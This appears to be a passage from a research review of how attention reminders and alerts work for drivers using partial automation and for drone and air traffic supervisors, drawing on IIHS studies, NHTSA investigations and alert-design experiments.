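Some reminders go to drivers who are paying attention but breaking the car's rules. Tesla, for example, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while using Autopilot, so a reminder is justified when a driver has both hands in their lap, even if they are watching the road.

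### From a silent icon to a lockout

Most systems start with a mild reminder, such as an icon, and escalate if the driver does not respond. A mild reminder is less annoying and less likely to startle the driver into braking or swerving. But a driver who is looking away may not see an icon, so later stages add sound or vibration. If these also fail, some cars slow down, which makes any collision less severe and gives a driver who is deliberately ignoring the reminders a reason to respond. Some then lock the driver out of the automation for a while.

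The Autopilot software that Mueller and colleagues studied had four stages:

| Stage | Display | Sound | Action by the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a text instruction and a flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon in the centre of the display | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip |

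The first stage could last about 15 seconds and the second about 10, although the software sometimes moved on sooner or skipped stages. Drivers could end a reminder without looking at the road, by nudging the steering wheel, turning a scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk.

### A month with Autopilot

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and MIT ran the study together. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month as if it were their own, after training that included an hour on the road. Cameras recorded their hands, faces and surroundings.

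The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 that monitored drivers' attention only through steering torque. Autopilot did not yet use the driver-facing cameras in these cars for this purpose.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended at the first, silent stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

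| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First-level reminders became 26% more frequent, while escalated reminders became 64% less frequent. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on few escalations (38 in the first week and 9 in the fourth), and the true decrease could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

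Over the whole month, 52% of the first-level reminders with usable video were false alarms for hands off the wheel. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel just before these reminders but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register.

Multiplying the weekly rates by the weekly percentages gives rough estimates of each type of reminder. Reminders to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. The share of reminders that were right about the driver's hands rose from 20% to 57%, although the sensor worked as before, because drivers were taking their hands off the wheel more.

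These estimates are rough because the number of reminders varied widely between drivers. The average was 276, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few drivers with very high counts may largely determine the percentages. The sample was also small, with only 14 drivers, 12 of them men.

### A faster response without more attention

The average first-level reminder lasted 3.45 seconds in the first week and 3.08 in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned to respond more quickly. But when drivers had both hands off the wheel, they took about as long to put one back in the fourth week (2.81 seconds) as in the first (2.77). The reminders may instead have become shorter because drivers who already had a hand on the wheel learned to nudge it right away.

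When drivers took both hands off the wheel again soon after a reminder, they did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

The researchers also compared what drivers did in the ten seconds before each first-level reminder, during it and in the ten seconds afterwards:

| Share of time around first-level reminders | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Both hands off the wheel | +33 percentage points |
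| One hand on the wheel | −26 |
| Two hands on the wheel | −7 |
| Looking down or over the shoulder | +9 |
| Looking at the car's display | −8 |
| Eating, using a phone, talking to passengers or doing other things unrelated to driving | +9 |

Drivers spent more time looking down or over their shoulder, but they spent less time looking at the display by almost the same amount, so the time they spent watching the road barely changed. Even so, looking at a phone is probably worse than looking at a display that shows the car's speed and whether Autopilot is on. The clearest changes were in what drivers did with their hands and how often they did something other than drive.

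Response time is a poor measure of whether a reminder has made a driver pay attention. One driver might nudge the wheel with a knee after one second and keep reading a message. Another might look up, check the car ahead and take the wheel after three seconds. Only the second driver would be ready to brake, despite responding more slowly.

The reminders did more to get drivers' hands back on the wheel than to reduce activities unrelated to driving. Over the whole month, drivers had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-level reminder and 35% of the time in the ten seconds after it. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving fell only from 26% to 23%.

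The reminders also briefly drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers watched the road 77% of the time before a reminder but 56% during it, because many looked at the display beside the steering wheel. Over a three-second reminder, that is about 0.6 seconds less time watching the road. Afterwards, they watched the road 74% of the time.

Some of the fall in escalations may also have had little to do with attention. In 31 of the 46 escalated cases with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel before the first stage began. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts where the driver's hands were visible. Some of these drivers may have thought that holding the wheel was enough and needed time to learn that they had to turn it.

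The researchers analysed behaviour only around reminders, so the study cannot show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. Drivers who usually held the wheel may have learned to nudge it before a reminder came, in which case their more careful driving would be missing from the later data. This could exaggerate the changes in the table, but it would not explain why reminders given when drivers had both hands off the wheel became more than three times as frequent per mile. About a third of first-level reminders lacked usable gaze data, often because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses.

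Mueller and colleagues found that periods of inattention became more frequent but shorter. Long glances away from the road are particularly dangerous, so the overall effect on safety could have been good or bad. The study had no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show that reminders caused the extra distraction. Drivers may instead have grown more comfortable with Autopilot, and without reminders they might have looked away for longer.

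### Why drivers kept responding to false reminders

In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of four in five reminders. The share of reminders that escalated fell from about 1 in 22 to 1 in 124 in later weeks. This is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, in which reminders given while a hand was on the wheel would have made drivers less willing to respond, and more reminders would have escalated.

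Sensible discounting can explain the difference. With an ordinary alert, a person loses nothing by ignoring a false one. With an attention reminder, ignoring a false one still leads to noise and eventually a lockout. Let B be the benefit of responding to a true reminder, C the cost of responding to a false one, and L the cost of the escalation that follows if the driver does nothing. Responding pays off when:

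PPV × (B + L) > (1 − PPV) × (C − L)

A nudge takes almost no effort, so L is larger than C and the right-hand side is zero or less, which makes responding worthwhile even if every reminder is false. Escalation can therefore keep compliance high without making drivers trust the reminders or do more than the sensor requires. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), IIHS president David Harkey warns against training drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

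A driver who nudges the steering wheel without looking at the road shows alert fatigue in one sense, since the definition includes careless responses as well as slow or missing ones. Drone operators whose aid gave many false alarms doubted its alerts and responded late, whereas an Autopilot driver could respond at once without considering whether the reminder was true.

Drivers may also learn to rely on the absence of reminders. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people who had used a system fairly briefly learned roughly how long they had before a reminder. A driver who knows this interval can treat it as permission to look at a phone, even though the sensor that triggers the reminders does not monitor the traffic ahead.

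Lockouts became rarer too, from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues see this as evidence that lockouts deter misuse. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects a change in one person's behavior. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them two seconds after a lockout. This suggests that some drivers had not noticed or understood the lockout message.

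IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems for *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The vast majority of those who had received attention reminders found them helpful and said they felt safer with them, so annoyance does not seem to be the main problem. However, these owners had chosen to keep using the automation, and feeling safer could encourage them to look away.

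### Distraction with Volvo's Pilot Assist

A companion study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), compared driving with and without partial automation. In it, 29 people in the Boston area each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steered, controlled speed, and used a torque sensor to detect when drivers had taken their hands off the wheel.

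Volvo changed the software twice during the research, so the drivers fell into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which let the automated steering stay on more continuously. Group C drove after the second, which added a picture of hands on a wheel, a change from amber to red, and increasingly urgent tones.

The researchers measured how much time drivers spent on distracting tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, eating or using the controls:

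| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half of the month they were more distracted with it. From the start, Group C was distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist, despite having the strongest reminders.

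The stronger reminders may have shortened the spells drivers spent with both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, these spells averaged 3.8 seconds in group C, compared with 11.1 seconds in group A. Volvo's representatives told Reagan and colleagues that shorter spells were consistent with the purpose of the updates. If the reminders did cause the difference, they got drivers to hold the wheel without making them less distracted, much like the reminders in the Tesla study.

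But the groups differed in other ways. For group C, the researchers recruited people who did more motorway driving, and they emphasised the benefits of the automation when training them. Group C also used Pilot Assist far more. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used it for only 0.6 hours in total, so the group's 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. Across all distracting tasks combined, group A's increase was not statistically significant. The researchers did not count reminders, so the study cannot show whether changes in distraction depended on how many each driver received.

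### The Autopilot recall and later rules

The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles. Its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside about half because, for example, Autopilot was off, another driver was at fault or there was too little information. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 fatal crashes involved apparent misuse that NHTSA considered foreseeable. The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence while doing too little to keep drivers engaged.

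Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly all it had sold in the United States. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, although it did not agree with the regulator's analysis. A software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended Autopilot for people who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

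A suspension that lasts beyond the current trip gives drivers a stronger reason to respond to reminders. But if nudging the steering wheel is still enough to avoid suspension, a distracted driver can nudge it more reliably. The effect of the recall therefore depends on how the car checks for attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether Tesla's update worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and notes that one part of it was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. Without the number of miles driven, the crash count can't show whether crashes became less common. By January 2026, Tesla had updated about 99% of the cars, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (NHTSA, 2026), which records installation but not results.

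Tesla has since changed its monitoring. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars using Full Self-Driving track the driver's eyes and head as well as the steering. Some owners defeat the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos suggest that the safeguards can fail, but a collection of online videos cannot show how often.

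Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi has also questioned a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". Unlike the other reminders, it recommends the automation to drivers just after the car has classified them as unfit to supervise it.

The Dutch vehicle authority approved the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. According to Popa, the approval followed 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. European drivers must pass a tutorial and quiz before using the system. Five more EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval by September 2026 without doing their own tests. The authority has kept its assessment confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot use it to check how drivers in Europe respond to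 reminders.

In its first round of safeguard ratings, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor, as reported in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). To be rated good, a system must monitor both gaze and hands and use several types of escalating alert, among other requirements, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). Both Tesla systems were rated poor, but Autobody News' *IIHS ratings expose driving automation flaws* notes that they were running software from before the recall, so the ratings are weak evidence about Tesla's current monitoring.

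### Do camera-based reminders work better?

A camera can detect long downward glances, like those of the safety driver in Tempe, but a torque sensor cannot. If the car requires the driver to look up, nudging the wheel with a knee should no longer be enough to end a reminder, though drivers can learn the limits of a camera too.

Suppose a car reminds a driver who has looked away for five seconds straight. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for four seconds and then at the road for one would look away 80% of the time without ever getting a reminder. A system that gave a reminder after a total of ten seconds of looking away within any half-minute would remind this driver after 12 seconds. It would also give more reminders to drivers who make several short, reasonable checks of a navigation map.

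Two fatal crashes suggest that this weakness matters in practice. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera to check whether drivers are watching the road. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed, and neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away. NTSB (2026) lists the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues. According to CNN (2026), investigators found that the monitoring let glances away from the road go undetected. One of the drivers was drunk and using a phone.

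*Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the board asked Ford to warn drivers about repeated short distractions over a long period. This would address the driver in the example who keeps looking back at the road just in time.

Investigators chose the crashes for their severity and had no comparison group, so the crashes are not evidence of whether cameras work better than torque sensors on average. The 2022 survey is also inconclusive. In it, 53% of people who used Cadillac's camera-monitored Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which requires hands on the wheel. But Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its advertisements showed them clapping along to music, so the camera may not have contributed to the difference.

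A fair test would give drivers the same car and automation but randomly assign them reminders based on steering-wheel torque, gaze or both. Researchers would need to record where drivers looked throughout each trip for several months, including between reminders. They would also need to measure how drivers responded to real hazards, because a driver who has learned to look up every few seconds may still miss that the car ahead is stopping.

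## How should an alert look, sound and explain itself?

An attention reminder only has to get a driver to look up. A drone supervisor who hears a battery warning also needs to know which drone it is about, how soon the battery could fail and whether the warning is likely to be true. If every fault produces the same chime, the supervisor has to check to find this out.

### Graded alerts

A graded alert has several levels, such as amber and red, that show either how urgent a problem is or how likely it is to be real. Cockpit alerts are graded by urgency. The US Department of Transportation (2013) divides them into warnings, cautions and advisories, depending on how soon the crew must act.

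An alert's urgency does not always match its likelihood of being real. A supervisor may have ten minutes to respond to a slow but certain battery drain, and only two seconds to respond to a possible obstacle ahead of a drone. If one colour scale shows both urgency and likelihood, the supervisor cannot tell whether amber means "probably false" or "real but not urgent".

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alerts in 1988. Their system had two levels of certainty for a possible problem and two for no problem. Wickens and Colcombe report that the extra levels did not affect performance on a simultaneous tracking task, but helped participants with the task that the alerts supported when the tracking was difficult.

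In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarm systems with two, three and four levels, including green. Forty-four students ran the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's earlier experiments, again deciding whether to repair containers they could not check. Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, and each system gave 68 alerts.

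| | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alerts answered | 38 of 68 (43% true) | 16 of 16 (88% true) | 16 of 16 (88% true) |
| Amber alerts answered | – | – | 12 of 18 (50% true) |
| Yellow alerts answered | – | 12 of 52 (29% true) | 1 of 34 (18% true) |
| Needless repairs (estimate) | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Faults ignored despite an alert (estimate) | 13 | 12 | 9 |

The estimates assume that students were no more likely to respond to a true alert than to a false one of the same colour. In the measured results, both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced missed faults. The cry-wolf effect persisted, but students now ignored mainly yellow alerts, which were the least likely to be true.

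The earlier rule for when to respond to an alert helps explain when a middle level is useful. The students lost as many points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, so an alert was worth answering only if it was more than 50% likely to be true. The two-level alert was only 43% likely to be true, so it was not worth answering. Adding a third level split it into red alerts that were worth answering and yellow ones that were better ignored.

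If missing a fault were far worse than making a needless repair, every alert in the table could be worth checking, and the colours would only show what order to check them in. For a drone that might crash, yellow should therefore mean "check this next" rather than "you may ignore this".

The top level also has to be clearly more trustworthy than an ordinary alert. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the top level was not clearly more trustworthy, and adding a third level brought no overall benefit. Colcombe likewise found in four experiments that a lower alert threshold harmed pilots' performance on other tasks, and that likelihood alerts did not make up for this harm.

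A stricter two-level alert may work as well as a graded one. In a later experiment with 60 students, the stricter alert was true 69% of the time. Only this alert and a four-level one helped students tell faulty containers from sound ones better than the lenient two-level alert did. The stricter system missed more faults, but the students using it missed the fewest, probably because they answered more of its alerts. The four-level system may have helped for a similar reason. Students answered 28 of the 34 red and amber alerts in the table but almost no yellow ones, as if the system had just two levels.

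Likelihood can also determine when an alert appears. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, describe a tool that warns US air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. It shows conflicts that are certain 20 minutes ahead and less likely ones later, down to a minimum of 10 minutes ahead. The lead time rises linearly with probability, so a conflict with even odds appears 15 minutes ahead. Some of the less likely conflicts may resolve themselves during the delay.

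### Sound, vision, touch and speech

A sound can reach someone who is looking away, but it also interrupts whatever that person is doing. Two theories predict different overall effects. According to multiple-resource theory, people can take in a sound and an image together more easily than two images, so a sound should help them both respond to the alert and perform a visual task such as flying. According to auditory pre-emption theory, a sound makes people drop the visual task, so they respond to the alert sooner but fly worse.

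Wickens and Colcombe's experiments did not settle whether a spoken alert pulls pilots' attention away from flying, an effect called pre-emption. In the first, pilots responded no faster to a voice than to a coloured border around the whole traffic display, which they could easily see while flying. The second, in which more of the alerts were false, gave some evidence of pre-emption.

A sound can disrupt work even when nobody responds to it. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite research in which irrelevant sounds impaired people's attention and memory, and the effect did not fade with repetition. So a supervisor who has learned to ignore a chime may still lose track of other work each time it sounds.

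Visual alerts are less intrusive and can stay on the screen until the supervisor is ready, but they are easy to miss. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin advise against using them alone for urgent hazards, because people concentrating on a conversation can overlook something in plain view. Flashing makes an alert easier to notice but makes text harder to read. They cite Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) research that recommends 20 to 60 flashes a minute for text and 120 to 300 for a symbol. They also suggest giving each priority its own shape as well as a colour, which helps people with poor colour vision.

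Vibration can reach someone whose eyes and ears are busy. In cockpit research that Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite, it helped people detect more failures and respond faster, even during visual tasks. But unexpected vibrations can startle people. People also distinguish the rhythm of vibrations more easily than their strength, so a faster pulse signals urgency better than a stronger one.

A spoken alert can name the problem, so people don't have to learn what each sound means, but listening takes time. Stanton and Baber's *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling* found that people responded more slowly to spoken alarms than to text, though they handled the faults about equally well. Other research found that pilots responded faster to recorded voice warnings than to equivalent visual ones. The results may differ because a voice can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, while someone already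 watching the screen can read a short message faster than a voice can say it.

An alert that uses more than one sense is harder to miss. Suppose a busy supervisor notices a flashing frame 80% of the time and a chime 90% of the time. If missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing the other, the supervisor misses both only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a demanding task can make someone miss both at once.

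*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) cites a driving experiment in which adding a tone to flashing icons shortened reaction times and improved lane keeping. It also cites research in which people generally preferred alerts that used several senses but found them more annoying, especially when they included touch.

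Annoyance matters more when most alerts are false. At the 45 false alarms an hour calculated earlier for six drones, a combined flash, chime and vibration would interrupt the supervisor every 80 seconds, nearly always for nothing. It makes more sense to save the full combination for the most urgent alerts, or to add vibration only if the supervisor does not respond.

### A spoken takeover request for a drone

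Gundappa and colleagues tested whether a takeover request works better if it includes the reason. They recruited 400 people online, with no drone experience required, and assigned 80 to each of five request designs. Each person watched ten videos of a simulated drone that flew itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then ran into trouble, such as strong wind at high altitude. The request lasted 10 seconds, and participants then had 7 seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying lower or landing.

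The simplest design used only beeps. Another used a beep and highlighted the relevant icons, such as wind speed and altitude, around the camera image. A third added a spoken sentence that described the problem but did not recommend an action.

| Design | Correct choices, all 20 scenarios | Correct choices, 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% |
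| Beep, highlighted icons and speech | 57.3% | 67.6% |

The design with speech was significantly more accurate than either of the others in the 13 selected scenarios, the only ones the researchers tested for statistical significance. They left out seven scenarios after seeing the results, so the gain of about 19 percentage points over beeps is probably an overestimate. Across all 20 scenarios, the gain was about 9 points.

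The explanations had a weakness in five of the excluded scenarios, where the drone had a damaged propeller or camera, an obstacle was in its path, and it could not land where it was. Many participants chose to land anyway. The request drew their attention to the damage but not to the icon showing that landing was impossible. A useful explanation may therefore need to cover what limits the operator's response as well as what has gone wrong.

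The other two designs changed how the request presented the same information. Participants chose no faster or more accurately with short phrases such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" than with full sentences. In the last design, each icon lit up only when the voice mentioned it, instead of from the first beep. Participants with these synchronised highlights were slower and less accurate on average, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.063 for speed and 0.142 for accuracy). The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the slower responses as a finding. If the effect is real, it may be because the highlights were visible for less time.

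The experiment cannot show whether speech delays a response. Participants took about 3 seconds with every design, but this was measured from the end of the 10-second request. An operator with 5 seconds to avoid a tree could not wait for the full message. Participants also had no other work to do and received no false requests, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to repeated spoken warnings during a shift.

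### What drone pilots ask for

In *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) asked drone pilots what kinds of alert they wanted. In an online survey, 55 pilots described 154 critical situations that had happened to them or realistically could. Of these, 56 involved collisions, 36 pilot error, 24 signal loss, 19 hardware faults and 17 battery problems.

Eight pilots then designed alerts for a control room with nine drones. They used a paper mock-up of the screen, coloured pens, a set of sounds, a speech program and a vibrating watch. Each pilot designed alerts for four dangers: a tree ahead, a bird ahead, a drone drifting out of range and a battery losing power in the cold.

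All 32 designs combined something visual with a sound. The pilots used colour in 26, icons in 21, a frame around the affected drone in 18 and text in 16. They chose beeps for 23, speech for 19 and vibration for 22. All eight pilots wanted alerts to become more intense as the danger grew. Two also wanted each type of problem to have a fixed alert, as in aviation, so they would recognise it immediately.

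These choices are a good source of ideas, but they don't show which alerts work. The pilots designed one alert at a time for dangers they knew to be real, and never had to work through an hour of false alarms. Nobody measured how quickly they noticed the alerts or how well they responded. A pilot who adds vibration to a collision warning on paper might switch the vibration off after a day of false warnings.

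### Showing the reason for an alert

Bahodi and colleagues found that a simple icon can save novices time by showing them where to look, but the supervisor still has to work out whether the alert is true. Putting the evidence in the alert makes this quicker. In the earlier example of twenty drones, 20-second checks of false alarms took up 83% of a supervisor's time. If the alert displayed the relevant readings and each check took 5 seconds, the checks would take up 21%.

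An experiment on drone search and rescue tested whether explanations have this kind of benefit. The eight participants all lived in Denmark, and five were from the national emergency management agency. They watched a map on which five simulated drones searched for a missing person. Each alert opened a photograph with a red box around an object that software had supposedly detected, and participants either marked the object for inspection by a search team or ignored it. In half of the trials, the alert also stated the type of object, its colours and the software's confidence as a percentage. Alerts appeared 6 or 14 times a minute.

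The explanations did not measurably speed up responses, which took an average of 3.7 seconds with explanations and 3.8 without. When they had explanations, participants also ignored more of the objects that deserved inspection, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The experiment had only eight participants, so it could easily have missed a benefit from explanations. The explained and unexplained alerts also used different photographs, and one of the explained sets had the lowest average resolution. Explanations could save little time, because participants could see the photograph either way. A supervisor who has to open another page to check a battery could gain much more from an explanation.

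All eight participants preferred the alerts with explanations, and some seemed to trust them too much. The participants rated the confidence percentage as the most useful part, and one reported relying on it quite a lot. But the percentage referred only to the type of object, so the software could be 95% sure it had found clothing even if the clothing clearly did not belong to the missing person.

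The evidence of over-trust comes mainly from comments and ratings. The researchers did not test how often a misleading percentage changed someone's decision, and participants did not tend to open high-confidence alerts first. Still, control-room staff could plausibly misunderstand a message such as "battery fault: 90%", which could mean a 90% chance of a fault or that the battery has lost 90% of its charge.

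Raw evidence, such as a battery's recent voltage and temperature, is less likely to cause this kind of over-trust than a percentage, which a supervisor can only believe or doubt. The evidence also has to be quick to read, because graphs of past readings reduced the number of drones the military operators could supervise. A likelihood is more useful when the supervisor cannot check the alert, as in the chemical plant experiments.

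### Guidance for air traffic control

The *Signal Design Handbook* is the most detailed of these sources on how to design an alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, who are anaesthetists at the University of Chicago, wrote it for the FAA, and the final version is dated May 2025. It represents their views rather than FAA policy. They propose four levels of priority:

| Priority | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
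| 1 | Immediate danger that needs urgent action | An occupied runway |
| 2 | Risk of harm that will need action soon | A predicted conflict between aircraft |
| 3 | Information that may need action | A fault in a radio beacon that guides landings |
| 4 | Equipment failure or diagnostic message | A radar outage |

A drone control room could not copy this list directly, because its most urgent alert may be an equipment fault, such as a failing motor. Its designers would also need to decide which events deserve an alert. The US Department of Transportation guidance for cockpits limits alerts to abnormal conditions and events that the crew need to know about.

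The handbook's design method covers 15 properties of an alert, including how noticeable and disruptive it is, who receives it and whether they can silence it. At least three controllers score an existing alert on each property from 0 to 5 and choose the three or more properties that matter most. Specialists interview the controllers about those properties and build a prototype, which the controllers score. The team repeats the process until the design is satisfactory.

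To reduce nuisance alerts, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin also suggest letting controllers tell the system when they are already handling a problem, which would silence the sound but leave a visual sign on the screen. The sound would return after a set time or if the danger grew, for example if two aircraft were 30 seconds from coming too close instead of 75. They suggest a single sound and an on-screen summary for several alarms with the same cause.

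Two studies tested the method. In one, controllers used it to evaluate the existing conflict alert. In the other, a small team used it to design an alarm for microbursts, which are sudden, powerful downdraughts. The team's choices matched those of a large sample of controllers at a national meeting. This match is good evidence that a small team can represent what other controllers want. As with the drone pilots' designs, it does not show that people would respond faster to the new alarm or miss fewer hazards.

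## How should the alert threshold and alert load be set?

Even a well-designed battery warning is little use if it sounds so often that the supervisor ignores it, or so rarely that it misses failing batteries. The threshold formula doesn't account for how false alerts change people's responses, so whoever sets the threshold also needs to know how large that change is.

### The detector and the operator as one system

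An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The number of hazards that a detector and its operator handle together is:

Hazards handled = hazards alerted × R + hazards found unaided

R is the chance that the operator responds to a true alert correctly and in time.

Suppose a drone's software makes 1,000 checks, 10 of which involve a hazard, and engineers can choose between two settings for the same detector. The sensitive setting catches 99% of hazards and gives false alerts on 10% of safe checks, while the strict setting catches 80% and gives false alerts on 0.3%. The table assumes that the supervisor finds no hazards unaided.

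| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9.9 | 8 |
| False alerts | 99 | 3 |
| Alerts that are true | 9% | 73% |
| Hazards handled if the supervisor answers every alert | 9.9 | 8 |
| Hazards handled if the supervisor answers as often as alerts are true | 0.9 | 5.8 |

The sensitive setting is better for a supervisor who responds to every alert, but the strict setting is far better for one who responds to alerts in proportion to how often they are correct, as many students did in the laboratory. You can't tell which setting is safer from the detector's figures alone, because it depends on how the supervisor responds.

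Air traffic controllers showed no measurable loss of compliance when almost half of their conflict alerts were false, while many students ignored nearly every alarm. A control room therefore can't safely assume that its supervisors will respond like either group. People can also respond more often to true alerts than to false ones, as participants did in the experiment with the drifting ball, so a control room has to measure the response to true alerts separately.

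Supervisors handle more hazards at the sensitive setting only if their response rate to true alerts is at least 81% of their rate at the strict setting. If they answer 73% of true alerts at the strict setting, they would have to answer at least 59% at the sensitive one. By a standard calculation, a control room needs about 150 true alerts at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about this size, from 75% to 60%. At ten true alerts a week, that would take 15 weeks per setting.

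The choice of setting matters less when drivers also find hazards without alerts. If a driver watching the road notices half of the hazards not already handled through alerts, the second kind of response leads to 5.5 hazards handled at the sensitive setting and 7.9 at the strict one.

Better detectors may also bring less benefit than their accuracy suggests. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, had 127 people try to detect signals with and without an aid. Aided participants always performed below the best level the aid made possible, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest.

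### What an extra alert costs

If each alert takes 20 seconds to review, the supervisor spends 36 minutes on alerts at the sensitive setting and less than 4 at the strict one. A supervisor who answers every alert handles 1.9 more hazards at the sensitive setting, and each additional hazard takes about 17 more minutes of reviewing alerts. That is a good use of time if each hazard could destroy a drone. But if the 1,000 checks all happen within an hour, alerts from this one drone take up 60% of the supervisor's time at the sensitive setting, which leaves too little for a second drone.

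An alert can also make the operator less likely to respond to later ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes two ways this could happen to people who receive risk predictions. In one model, people have a limited capacity to respond, and even true alerts use some of it up. In the other, people respond less after they learn that earlier predictions were wrong. Cutting false alerts is enough to solve the loss of trust, but solving the capacity problem requires cutting true alerts as well.

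Designers can make software account for people's limited attention. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), software that runs a simulated electricity grid has an "attention budget". Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget refills by 1.5 units a day while no alarms are raised. The software also loses 200 points if the grid blacks out without an alarm between 10 minutes and an hour beforehand, so it has to save its alarms for serious trouble. The refill rate is a design choice and isn't based on measurements of how quickly people recover.

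### When to alert, log or act alone

Software that suspects a hazard can alert the operator, record the event silently for later review, or act by itself. The value of each option depends on the probability that the hazard is real, q:

Alert = q × R × B − C − (1 − q) × K

Act alone = q × A × B − (1 − q) × D

Log silently = 0

B is the harm that successful action prevents, C is the harm from the interruption, and K is the harm from lost compliance after a false alert. A is the chance that the automation's own action works, and D is the harm that action does if there was no hazard. The rule is to choose the option with the highest value.

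Suppose a drone's battery may be failing. Preventing a crash earns 1,000 points, and interrupting the supervisor loses 1. A false alert loses another 10, which would be the right penalty if each false alert made the supervisor a tenth of a percentage point less likely to respond to each of the next ten true alerts. The supervisor responds correctly 80% of the time. The drone can also land by itself, which works 90% of the time but subtracts 50 points if the battery is sound.

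| Probability that the battery is failing | Value of an alert | Value of acting alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −7 | −45 | Log silently |
| 10% | 70 | 45 | Alert |
| 60% | 475 | 520 | Act alone |

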